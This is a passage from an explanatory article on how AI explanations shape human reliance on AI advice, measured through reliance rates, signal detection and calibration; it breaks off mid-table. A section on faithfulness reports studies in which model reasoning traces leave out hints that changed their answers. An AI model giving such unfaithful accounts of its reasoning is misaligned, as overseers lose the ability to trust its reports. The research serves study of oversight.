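# How AI explanations affect human decisions

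## AI advice, explanations and the person who decides

An AI explanation is information that a computer system displays with its answer to account for that answer. Usually, a model gives an answer about a case, the system presents an explanation of that answer, and a person makes the final decision. The person might be a radiologist examining a chest X-ray or a loan officer reviewing a loan application. The field that builds these explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. Much of its work concerns "black boxes", models such as large neural networks whose calculations are too complicated for anyone to read directly.

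There are two reasons to keep a person in the decision even though the model is often more accurate. The first is that somebody has to answer for the result. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, points out that responsibility stays with people even where AI takes over much of the task. The second is that models make mistakes, and the person may know something about the case that the model was never given.

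Reliance means following the AI's answer. Researchers distinguish this behaviour from trust, which is an attitude. For example, a loan officer can distrust a model and still follow it. Overreliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance means following the right answers and rejecting the wrong ones. To do that, the person needs some way to tell them apart, which an explanation is supposed to provide.

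### One loan application, explained four ways

Suppose a nurse asks a bank for €15,000 to repair a roof. The bank's model estimates a 24% chance that the nurse will default, against 8% for the average applicant. The bank's cut-off is 20%, so the screen in front of the loan officer reads "decline". (The figures are invented.)

A *feature attribution* scores how much each input contributed to the output. Here it might start from the average applicant's 8%, add 9 points for the nurse's existing debts, 6 for being only four months into the current job and 5 for two late payments last year, then subtract 4 for ten years as a customer of the bank, giving 24%. In many attribution methods, the contributions add up exactly to the difference between this output and the average one. A *heatmap* is a feature attribution laid over an image, for instance with colour on the patch of an X-ray that contributed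 most to the output "pneumonia".

A *counterfactual explanation* states which change to the input would have changed the output. For example, if the nurse had €9,000 of existing debt instead of €14,000, the model's answer would have been "approve". This shows where the model's decision boundary lies, but not whether debt deserves so much weight or whether paying off €5,000 would actually make the nurse a safer borrower.

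An *example-based explanation* supports the output by showing similar past cases. Haag describes these as cases whose outcomes resemble the model's prediction. The officer might see three earlier borrowers with comparable incomes, debts and job histories, all of whom defaulted. An officer who sees only those cases learns nothing about the comparable borrowers who repaid.

A *narrative explanation* is a rationale in ordinary prose, now usually written by a language model. It might read: "Existing debts are high for this income, and a recent job change makes the income less certain. The long relationship with the bank does not outweigh these risks." If the adviser is itself a language model, the officer may also see a *reasoning trace*, the intermediate steps the model shows before or with its answer.

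Haag, drawing on an earlier classification by Mohseni and colleagues, sorts most of these by the question a user might ask the model. Attributions answer "why?", counterfactuals answer "how to?" (how to get a different output), and examples answer "what else?" (what other cases are similar).

The nurse moved from one hospital to another, on a permanent contract with better pay, but the model has only the entry "months in current job: 4". An officer who reads the attribution can see that six points of the estimate come from the short time in the job, which hardly matters in this case. Without those points the estimate is roughly 18%, under the cut-off, so the officer approves a loan that the AI would have refused. If the nurse repays it, this is an example of *error recovery*, in which the person answers correctly when the AI is wrong.

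But the narrative mentions the same job change and makes it sound like a sensible reason to decline. An officer in a hurry could read it and become more confident in the wrong decision than if they had seen only the word "decline."

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The optimistic version of that story assumes that the attribution reflects what the model did. *Faithfulness* is how well an explanation reflects what produced the model's output. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to a reader, and an explanation can have either property without the other.

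How far an explanation can differ from the model's actual calculation depends on the kind of model. Some banks score applicants with a simple points table, and an explanation that lists those points is automatically faithful because adding them up is the whole calculation. Haag calls such models intrinsically interpretable. For a black box, engineers use post-hoc methods, which probe a model after its training, for example by scrambling one input at a time and recording how the output changes. These methods produce approximations of varying quality.

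A written narrative can be even further removed from the source of the decision. A language model given the nurse's file and the word "decline" will produce good reasons for declining, even if it has no access to the scoring model. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, describes this arrangement as a predictor followed by a narrator. Wang is writing about the use of language models to explain *human* choices, but the same reasoning applies here. If readers rate the rationale as coherent and sensible, their ratings are evidence about the text, but they don't show whether the text has anything to do with the source of the decision. People's explanations of their own choices can be unfaithful too. Wang cites experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly altered.

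Reasoning traces can also omit what changed a model's answer, even though the model generates them on its way to that answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models (models that anyone can download). Young recorded each model's answers to 498 multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions again with a hint that pointed to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. When a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had evidently changed its answer, so a faithful trace should mention it. The traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 switches, with rates ranging from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. Model size did not predict the rate.

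So in roughly three cases out of ten, the trace gave other grounds for an answer that the hint had produced. The exact figure is uncertain, because another language model judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint, and a second automatic procedure put the overall acknowledgement rate at 82.6%. Young's hints were also blunter than those in earlier work, which may have made them easier to mention. The differences between hints are perhaps more informative than the average. Traces acknowledged hints about illicit access to the answer key in 79.4% of cases, but acknowledged a claim that the model itself had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation in only 35.5%. A cruder keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only about 28.6% of final answers, which users are most likely to read.

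Even a complete reasoning trace may mislead a reader about which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured a step's importance by restarting the model many times from just before and just after it, and comparing how often the model reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, two steps looked almost alike, each raising a possible error in the set-up. One had no effect on the outcome, while the other uncovered a wrong sign in a coordinate and increased the probability of the final answer from about 52% to about 94%. Language models that tried to identify the important steps from the text alone beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best achievable score.

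People seem to be bad at identifying how steps in an AI's reasoning text influence one another. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked participants which step in a reasoning text had influenced a later step. They were right 29% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. On questions where participants largely agreed, the majority's choice was right only 42% of the time, which suggests that readers share an interpretation of the text that is often wrong.

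How much an unfaithful explanation should worry the loan officer depends on what the officer wants from it. It can still contain true and relevant statements about the nurse, which the officer can check against the file. But it cannot show whether or where the model went wrong. If the output depended on the job change and the explanation mentions only debts, the officer has no way to notice this.

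### The original hope

The idea that a computer adviser should explain its reasons is about half a century old. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, an expert system (a program that reasons from hand-written rules) that recommended antibiotics for serious infections. When MYCIN asked a question, a doctor could type WHY, and the program would print the rule it was working through. Its builders thought doctors would want to inspect the reasoning before accepting the advice, and would overrule the advice where the reasoning was poor. Making the explanations faithful took almost no extra work, because MYCIN printed the same rule it was using.

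Machine learning removed that, but the hope remained. In 2017, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched its Explainable AI programme to help users understand AI systems, manage them effectively and trust them appropriately. An explanation that raised trust in every case would fail the last of these aims whenever the system was wrong.

In the 2019 review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Tim Miller criticised researchers for relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, and drew on philosophy and psychology instead. Miller found that people ask contrastive questions (why "decline" *rather than* "approve"?), expect a few selected causes instead of a full list, and treat explaining as a kind of conversation. In Haag's summary, whether an explanation works depends on the social and cognitive processes that transfer knowledge to the person.

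In all these versions, the expected benefit is that people who see the reasons will accept good advice and reject bad advice. This requires them to read the reasons and know enough to judge them. The reasons behind wrong answers must also look worse, on the whole, than the reasons behind right ones. This condition held reasonably well for MYCIN, because a specialist could recognise a bad rule. It is much less likely to hold for a language model, which can write an equally fluent paragraph for either answer.

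### What European law asks for

European law also requires explanations, though largely for the applicant's sake rather than the officer's. *Article 86* of the EU's AI Act, in the AI Act Service Desk's consolidated text, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, if the system counts as high-risk and the decision significantly affects them. Article 14 covers the officer's role by requiring human oversight of high-risk systems. As of early December 2026, much of this does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements, including oversight, to 2 December 2027 for a list of uses that, according to the National Law Review, includes credit assessment. The regulation did not change the date for Article 86, which was 2 August 2026. But the right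 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying those were postponed, so it is unclear whether the nurse could invoke it yet. Consumer credit law provides a clearer right. According to Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026), a revised directive applies from 20 November 2026. Its Article 18(8), in the copy on the legal site Lawplayer, entitles consumers to a clear and comprehensible explanation of a credit assessment that used automated processing of their data. According to an opinion piece from the research programme AlgoSoc, the EU's data-protection regulation, the GDPR, already contains a right to explanation, and Article 86 matters only where that right does not apply. These laws require explanations to be clear to the person affected, and an explanation could fully meet that standard without improving the officer's judgment.

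### Fast thinking, effortful thinking and automation bias

Psychologists often distinguish fast thinking from slow thinking, a distinction that Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) popularized. Fast thinking is automatic and nearly effortless. The officer sees "decline" and a row of red bars, and the case feels settled. Slow thinking takes concentration, as when the officer asks what "months in current job: 4" means for a nurse and checks the file to find out. People use slow thinking sparingly. This is reasonable, because an officer with forty applications cannot work through every one from scratch, and the AI is usually right.

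People given an explanation therefore still have the easier option of accepting the AI's answer without checking it. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), the researcher Helena Vasconcelos describes an earlier experiment on reading comprehension. Participants could check the AI either by doing the reading themselves or by working through its summary and explanation. Both took about the same effort, and Vasconcelos was not surprised that people did neither and accepted the AI's answer.

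*Automation bias* is the tendency to over-rely on an automated system's output instead of searching and judging for oneself. Researchers who studied pilots and other operators described two forms of it. In errors of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine although other evidence contradicts it. In errors of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm. A loan officer makes the first error by following the model's advice to decline the nurse, even though the new contract is in the file, and the second by approving a fraudulent application that the model failed to flag. The AI Act names the bias, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of naming it. The Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that enables human overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency. This is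 a modest demand, because people can be aware of a bias and still fail to resist it.

An explanation could weaken or strengthen this tendency. It gives an officer who is already thinking hard specific claims to check, and some of those checks will expose errors. An officer who is thinking fast may instead take it as another sign that the AI's answer is sound, and so as a reason to stop checking. Both officers might call the explanation helpful and agree with the AI more often than before. Agreement alone is therefore weak evidence that explanations improve decisions, since it can rise as easily on the AI's wrong answers as on its right ones. Do explanations help people tell the two apart, or do they only raise agreement with both?

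## How reliance, accuracy and calibration are measured

To find out whether an explanation does more than make people agree with the AI more often, researchers need cases with known answers, such as old loans that borrowers have repaid or defaulted on. They can then sort each decision into one of four categories by whether the AI was right and whether the person followed it.

| | Person follows the AI | Person rejects the AI |
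|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance, and error recovery if the person's own answer is correct |

When a task has only two options, such as "approve" and "decline", anyone who rejects the AI's wrong answer gives the correct one. With more options, people can reject the AI's answer and pick another wrong one, so finding the correct answer is harder than rejecting a wrong one.

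The overreliance rate is the share of the AI's wrong answers that a person follows, and the underreliance rate is the share of its right answers that the person rejects. The overall rate of following combines the two rows of the table and is a poor guide to how accurate the decisions are. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, imagine an AI that is right in seven cases out of ten and a person who follows seven of its ten answers. If those are the seven right answers, the person decides all ten cases correctly. If the person follows all three wrong answers and rejects three right ones, only four decisions are correct. Conversely, a person who reaches 70% accuracy with this AI may have followed anywhere from 40% to 100% of its advice.

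### From reliance to accuracy

For a two-option task, three numbers determine how accurate the final decisions are. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy, *a* the rate at which people follow it when it is right, and *b* the rate at which they follow it when it is wrong (the overreliance rate). Then:

accuracy = *p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)

The first term covers the right answers that people accept, and the second covers the wrong answers that they reject. In tasks with more than two options, the error recovery rate replaces (1 − *b*). *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports all the figures needed to check the formula. Participants answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that was right on six. Those who saw an explanation written by a language model agreed with 89.2%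 of the AI's right answers and recovered from 47.5% of its wrong ones. The formula gives 0.6 × 89.2% + 0.4 × 47.5% = 72.5%, which matches the reported accuracy.

The effect of an explanation is the difference from a prediction-only condition, a comparison group that sees the AI's answer without an explanation. If the explanation changes *a* by Δ*a* and *b* by Δ*b*, then:

change in accuracy = *p*·Δ*a* − (1 − *p*)·Δ*b*

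An explanation that raises *a* and lowers *b* helps at any level of AI accuracy. If it raises both, its overall effect depends on the AI's accuracy, *p*, and is zero when *p* = Δ*b* / (Δ*a* + Δ*b*).

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an explanation raises *a* from 90% to 96.25% and *b* from 60% to 80%. If the AI is right in 80 cases out of 100, people accept five more right answers and four more wrong ones, so accuracy rises from 80% to 81%. If the AI is right in only 60 cases, they gain 3.75 correct decisions and lose eight, so accuracy falls from 70% to 65.75%. The explanation improves accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 76% of the time. The same change in behaviour can therefore improve decisions in one experiment and harm them in another, depending on how often the AI is right.

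Researchers often choose *p* themselves, and they tend to set it well below the model's real accuracy. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of a model that was 86% accurate, but they selected reviews so that it was right on only half. In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) used a loan model with 83% accuracy on its test data and picked cases so that it was right on five out of eight, or 62.5%. Participants saw only the 83% figure. Researchers have a good reason to lower *p*, since an AI that rarely errs gives them few chances to observe overreliance. But the invented explanation above would raise accuracy by 2.6 points when *p* is 86% and lower it by 6.9 points when *p* is 50%. An experimenter who tested it at 50% could conclude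 that it was harmful, even though it would have helped users of the actual model.

A study that reports *a* and *b* separately lets readers redo the calculation for a different level of AI accuracy. The result is approximate, because people may follow an AI less once they notice that it is often wrong, and the errors researchers choose may be unusually easy or hard to spot. The formula also gives all mistakes equal weight, which may not suit a bank that loses €15,000 on a bad loan.

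Higher accuracy also doesn't show that an explanation helped people notice the AI's errors. If an explanation raises the rates at which people follow right and wrong advice by the same number of points, their decisions improve whenever the AI is right more than half the time. This may have happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where explanations raised a combined score of appropriate reliance by 2.1 points when the AI gave a single overall verdict and by 3.8 points when its advice was split by type of input. But the effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). The paper warns against taking the higher score as a sign that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

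People's final decisions can be highly accurate and still leave room for improvement. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore compares them with the best decisions possible using both the person's information and the AI's.

### Changed answers

So far, "following" has meant giving the same answer as the AI. Some of this agreement is coincidence, because a person who already thought "decline" has not been influenced by an AI that agrees. In many experiments, people therefore answer once before they see the AI's advice and again afterwards. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, 20 of which used this procedure.

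The simplest measure is the switching rate, the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. It doesn't show whether those changes were correct. For example, two loan officers, Anna and Boris, might each decide 100 applications with an AI that is right on 80. Each officer alone gets 70 right and disagrees with the AI on 30. The AI is right in 20 of those disagreements and the officer in the other ten. In the 70 cases where they agree, both are right in 60 and wrong in ten, and the officers keep their answers.

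| | Anna | Boris |
|---|---|---|
| Switches when the AI is right | 15 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Switches when the AI is wrong | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Switching rate | 60% | 60% |
| Final agreement with the AI | 88% | 88% |
| Relative AI reliance | 75% | 60% |
| Relative self-reliance | 70% | 40% |
| Final accuracy | 82% | 76% |

Anna and Boris switch equally often and end up agreeing with the AI equally often. But Boris is as likely to switch to a wrong answer as to a right one, and would have done better by accepting everything the AI said. Anna achieves *complementary performance*, meaning the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

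Schemmer and colleagues define two measures that distinguish between the officers. *Relative AI reliance* is how often a person switches to the AI's answer when their initial answer was wrong and the AI's was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often a person keeps their initial answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong. A perfect decision-maker would score 100% on both.

In the hotel review experiment, which had 200 participants, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the model. It raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a borderline result (p = 0.05), while relative self-reliance fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, which was not statistically significant. Schemmer and colleagues argue that people cannot simply have been agreeing with the AI more often, since this would also have reduced their self-reliance significantly. This is plausible, but the experiment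 was too small to rule out a larger drop in self-reliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that the two measures clearly moved in opposite directions. Explanations that included examples produced higher relative AI reliance than feature attributions did, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation at all. If the study had reported only one measure, whether the examples appeared to help or harm could have depended on which one it chose.

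Both measures leave out every case in which the person and the AI initially agree. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these cases because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. But in some of these cases both are wrong, and a good explanation might expose the mistake by showing the officer that the AI reached the same answer for a bad reason. Asking for an initial answer also changes the task, since people may think harder about the case or become attached to their first answer.

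Studies also define overreliance differently. Anna follows 13 of the AI's 20 wrong answers, so her overreliance rate in the four-cell table is 65%. If we count only those cases in which she was initially right, she switches in three out of ten, or 30%. Raees and Papangelis's formula divides those three switches by all 30 initial disagreements, which gives 10%. Of their 22 studies, ten compare only the final answer with the AI's, ten use the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two classify the AI's influence as beneficial or detrimental. Percentages from different studies are therefore comparable only if their denominators match.

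When people give a number instead of choosing an option, researchers can measure how far they move toward the advice. The *weight of advice* is the distance from the first estimate to the final one, divided by the distance from the first estimate to the advice. If an officer puts the nurse's risk of default at 10%, sees the model's 24% and settles on 17%, the weight of advice is 7/14, or 0.5. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. Like the switching rate, the weight of advice measures influence, so a high value is good only if the advice was better than the person's first estimate.

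### Telling right from wrong, or agreeing more

Signal detection theory, which began as a way to analyse how radar operators pick out a faint signal from noise, offers a way to separate the ability to spot errors from a general readiness to agree. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies it to AI advice by treating right advice as the signal and wrong advice as the noise. *Sensitivity*, written *d′*, is how well a person distinguishes the two. *Bias*, written *c*, is the person's general tendency to accept or reject advice regardless of its quality, with negative values for people who lean towards accepting. The standard formulas are:

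*d′* = *z*(*a*) − *z*(*b*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*a*) + *z*(*b*)]

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If someone follows right and wrong advice equally often, *d′* is 0.

In the earlier example, people without the explanation follow 90% of the AI's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, which gives *d′* = 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03 and *c* = −0.77. With the explanation, the rates are 96.25% and 80%, so *d′* = 1.78 − 0.84 = 0.94 and *c* = −1.31. The explanation has made people slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones and much more inclined to agree. They still make better decisions when the AI is 80% accurate, because agreeing more often helps when the AI is usually right. *Beyond AI advice* makes the general point that a bias towards accepting the AI's advice improves performance when the AI is more accurate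 than the person, and can harm it when the person is more accurate.

Of these measures, *d′* most directly shows whether explanations help people catch errors, but it needs more data than most experiments collect from each person. If the AI is right in five of a study's eight cases and someone follows it in all five, their rate is 100%, for which *z* is infinite. A common fix is to add half a case to the count and one to the total, which gives 5.5 out of 6, or about 92%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction to measure how well people tell AI teammates from human ones. In a study with only eight cases, the correction can noticeably affect the result. The formulas also assume that a person's impressions of right and wrong advice follow bell curves of equal width, which may not be true.

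Researchers can also define the signal as a fact about the case, such as whether the borrower will default. Bias then describes how much evidence an officer needs before declining. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses this definition to compare AI systems that recommend an answer with systems that help people weigh hypotheses, and argues that two designs can lead to equal accuracy even if one shifts this threshold. For example, an explanation full of risk factors might make officers decline more good borrowers and approve fewer bad ones. Their accuracy could stay the same, but the nurse would be less likely to get the loan.

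### Confidence and calibration

Calibration is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. It matters because an officer who feels unsure can reread the file or ask a colleague. Suppose Anna says she is 90% sure of each of ten decisions and gets seven right, then 60% sure of each of ten others and gets six right. Three common measures describe different aspects of this record.

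The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a correct decision as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. Each correct decision at 90% confidence adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the total, and each wrong one adds 0.81. Anna's average over all 20 decisions is 0.245. Someone who always said "50%" would score 0.25, so her ratings are barely more informative than a constant 50%.

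*Calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of decisions. Anna's confidence is 20 points too high in the first group and matches her accuracy in the second, so her calibration error is 10 points. The *confidence-accuracy correlation* is higher when people are more confident in their correct decisions than in their wrong ones. Anna's correlation is only about 0.10.

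A person can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. If Boris says he is 65% sure of every decision and gets 13 of 20 right, his calibration error is zero, but no one can use his ratings to choose which decisions to check again. If Anna had added 10 points to every rating, her correlation would be unchanged, but her calibration error would have doubled. An explanation that raised people's confidence equally on every decision would have the same effect, and this would not show up in a study that reported only the correlation.

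Many experiments ask people to rate their confidence from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. A rating of 4 out of 5 is not a probability, so researchers cannot compute a Brier score or a calibration error from it directly. They can still check whether confidence and accuracy rise and fall together, but they cannot measure how overconfident people are. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people solved visual puzzles and could revise their answers after seeing the AI's answer, then again after seeing an explanation. The explanation left accuracy almost unchanged (49.8% before and 48.8% after), but average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

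### Why trust ratings cannot replace these measures

Asking people whether they trust an AI or understand its explanations is much easier than recording what they do when it is wrong. In a typical trust questionnaire, people say whether they agree with statements such as "I think I can trust the AI." Their answers concern the system as a whole, whereas appropriate reliance depends on decisions about individual cases. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and confidence in one's own judgment also affect what people do.

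People's reports of their own reliance predict their behaviour only moderately. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance had a correlation of 0.425 with following the AI's recommendations, which accounts for about 18% of the variation between people. Because this measured following in general, it does not show whether the people who reported more reliance followed the right recommendations.

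In the hotel review experiment, participants who trusted the AI more had higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance, so they accepted more of its right answers and more of its wrong ones. In signal detection terms, this looks like a bias toward accepting the AI's advice, with no sign of greater sensitivity to whether the advice was right. The explanations barely changed average trust (4.45 out of 7 without them and 4.40 with them), but relative AI reliance rose by nine points, an effect that measuring trust alone would have missed.

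Cohen and colleagues found a similar gap on the LSAT questions. Error recovery differed significantly between advice formats, from 27.5% with the AI's answer alone to 47.5% with the language model's explanation. Trust ratings did not differ significantly among the three formats that added something to the answer. With only 20 people per group, the study could easily have missed a real difference in trust, and the language model's explanations received the highest average rating. So trust ratings sometimes agree with behaviour, but researchers can only tell by measuring behaviour as well.

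Ratings of understanding have the same weakness. In Cau and Spano's loan study of 288 participants, people found counterfactual explanations harder to understand than feature attributions. Yet counterfactuals showed a trend towards higher accuracy, while feature attributions did not produce the advantage the researchers had predicted. The trend did not reach the study's significance threshold, and direct comparisons between the conditions found no reliable differences, so this is weak evidence that counterfactuals work better. But the results do not support the idea that the explanations people find clearest help them most.

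Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and conclude that impressions such as trust and confidence do not necessarily reveal whether people rely on an AI appropriately. Twenty of the studies collected ratings of such impressions alongside measures of behaviour. These ratings can help a bank learn whether its officers would willingly use a system, and low trust may help explain why they reject good advice. But the ratings can't show whether an officer who trusts the model would notice its mistakes.

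## How experiments isolate the effect of an explanation

Suppose a bank gives half of its loan officers a model's answer with an explanation and leaves the other half to decide alone. If the first half make better decisions, the answer and explanation together evidently help, but the whole benefit could come from the answer. A model that is more accurate than the officers can improve their decisions even if they never read its explanations. To find out what the explanation adds, the bank needs a third, prediction-only group that sees the same answers for the same applications without the explanations.

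*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with all three groups. In it, 102 people saw photographs of 24 meals and judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. People without AI got 46% right, people with the AI's answer got 68%, and people who also saw explanations got 74%. Comparing the last group only with the no-AI group would attribute a gain of 28 points to the explanations, but 22 of those points came with the AI's answer alone. The simulated AI was right on 75% of the meals, so people could have done just as well by accepting all its answers.

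Even the remaining six points are uncertain. The prediction-only group had 19 people, against 65 who saw explanations. The reported significance test (p = 0.02) has 2,014 degrees of freedom, almost exactly the number of answers these 84 people gave (84 × 24 = 2,016). The test therefore seems to treat every answer as independent. Answers from the same person tend to be similar, so this makes the result look more certain than it is. However, the researchers repeated the experiment with an almost identical set-up and got the same main results.

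### Comparing groups

In a *between-groups* experiment, each person sees only one version of the screen. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in skill and patience, so a difference in their decisions comes from the screen or from chance.

An experiment can isolate the effect of an explanation only if the AI gives every group the same answers. This takes some care with a language model, because asking for a different kind of explanation can change its answer. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o predict people's income bracket or whether students would pass a course. They used three prompts to ask for neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanations. The predictions matched across all three prompts for 56 of 58 people and 55 of 58 students, and the researchers used only the matching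 cases. They then showed 320 participants the predictions, either alone or with one kind of explanation. Participants' accuracy did not differ measurably between the groups, but they followed the AI more often with neutral explanations than with none.

Researchers can also show each person both versions, a *within-subjects* design. This needs fewer participants because careful people can no longer end up mostly in one group by chance. But people carry over what they learn from one version to the other. An officer who learns from the explanations that the model overrates short job tenure will still know it when working without them. Researchers usually vary the order to balance such effects, as Buçinca and colleagues did when comparing two types of explanation, but the effects remain in the data.

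### Answers before and after the advice

Most studies of appropriate reliance ask participants for an initial choice before showing them the AI's recommendation. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), which tested whether workers avoid AI advice for fear of how it looks, did the same. Comparing participants' choices before and after shows how the advice influenced them. Separating the effect of the explanation from that of the recommendation also requires a group that goes through the same steps but sees only the recommendation.

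The first answer also has to be independent of the explanation, which can be hard to ensure. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. In a pilot, participants estimated each apartment's price, saw the model's prediction and then revised their estimate. Those who could see a simple formula behind the predictions soon gave first estimates that were closer to the predictions they were about to see, apparently because they had learned the formula from earlier apartments. Measuring only how far they revised their estimates toward the prediction would have missed this influence. In the full experiment, participants gave all twelve first estimates before they were told about the model.

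Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzle experiment used a *staged reveal*, which showed the AI's answer first and the explanation in a separate last step. This allows each person's responses to be compared before and after the explanation. But the last step also gives people more time and another chance to answer, which could change their confidence whatever the explanation contains. A control group that gets the same pause and chance to answer without an explanation would separate these effects from the effect of the explanation. The procedure also differs from most real screens, where the answer and the reasons appear together and people have not already committed to an answer twice.

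### Placebo explanations

Any explanation makes a screen look more thorough. A *placebo explanation* has the form of a reason but no useful content. An example is "The model recommends declining because its analysis of the application led to this result." If people follow the AI as often with this sentence as with a real explanation, the content of the real one probably did not persuade them.

A fair placebo should resemble the real explanation in length and layout, since people might respond to a longer text simply because it is longer. It should also take similar effort. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), which used AI to make distant policy risks feel closer, the placebo group used the same tool to write about unrelated subjects, such as meeting a celebrity. Readers may also notice that a placebo explanation is empty and resent it. They might then reject more advice than they would have with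 no explanation, which would make the real explanation look better than it is. An experiment with a placebo therefore still needs a group that sees only the prediction.

### Planted errors

Researchers often plant mistakes in an AI's advice so that they have enough to study. In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), participants ran a simulated lemonade stand with an algorithm that recommended how many cups to make. The advice was perfect for several days and then badly wrong on day seven. This design lets researchers compare how people with and without explanations react when a reliable adviser suddenly fails. But because there was only one main error, the result may depend on the peculiarities of that day.

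Planted errors can also suit one kind of explanation better than another. In one of the food examples, the simulated AI mistook apples and beets for avocados and bacon. An explanation that lists the ingredients the AI identified reveals this mistake. The same list would be much less useful if the AI had recognised every ingredient but overestimated the fat in cheese. Errors sampled from a real model avoid this problem because nobody chose them for how visible they are.

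### Predicting the model's answer

In *forward simulation*, people see a case and try to predict the model's output. *WebXAII* (2025), a software framework for running such studies, describes a version in which the participant acts as a "meta-predictor" and guesses the model's prediction from the explanation. People who score highly have learned how the model behaves, but may still not recognise when it is wrong. For example, a loan officer could know exactly how heavily the model penalises a recent job change and wrongly think the penalty is reasonable.

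Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of an explanation in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people. Participants saw eight facts about each New York apartment and a model's prediction of its price. The model used either all eight facts or only two, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and only some participants could see its formula. The two-feature formula included $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. All versions gave the same predictions for the typical apartments, so only the presentation varied.

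In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula best predicted the model's output, but they did not follow its predictions measurably more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with a hidden formula. Following the model more closely would have helped them, because its estimates for typical apartments were better than their own.

The researchers also showed everyone an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's price was far too high. People who could see either formula stayed closer to this price than people who could not. The invented apartment had no true price, so the researchers could measure how far people moved from the model's price but not how accurate they were. To measure accuracy, they used a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who could see a formula made larger errors on it than people who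 could not, and people with no model made the smallest errors.

A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave similar results. In the third, people estimated every price before they encountered the model, and the harm from seeing the formula disappeared. In the fourth, some participants received a warning about the unusual mix of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the formula again made people worse at correcting the model if they had not been warned, but made no measurable difference if they had.

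Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula overloaded people with information, so they failed to notice how odd the apartment was. The effect of the warning supports this. They also considered *anchoring*, the tendency of an earlier number to pull later estimates towards it. In the first two experiments, people saw their own guess of the model's prediction while making their final estimate, and those who knew the formula had guessed high. But the harm persisted in the fourth experiment, which left out the guessing, so anchoring on those guesses cannot be the whole explanation.

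Buçinca and colleagues compared forward simulation with real decisions. In a separate experiment, 183 people saw the meals and their true fat content, then predicted what the AI would decide. For half of the meals, the explanation showed four similar plates, and for the other half it listed the ingredients the AI had recognised.

| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
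| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Share of people who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| **Making the decision** | | |
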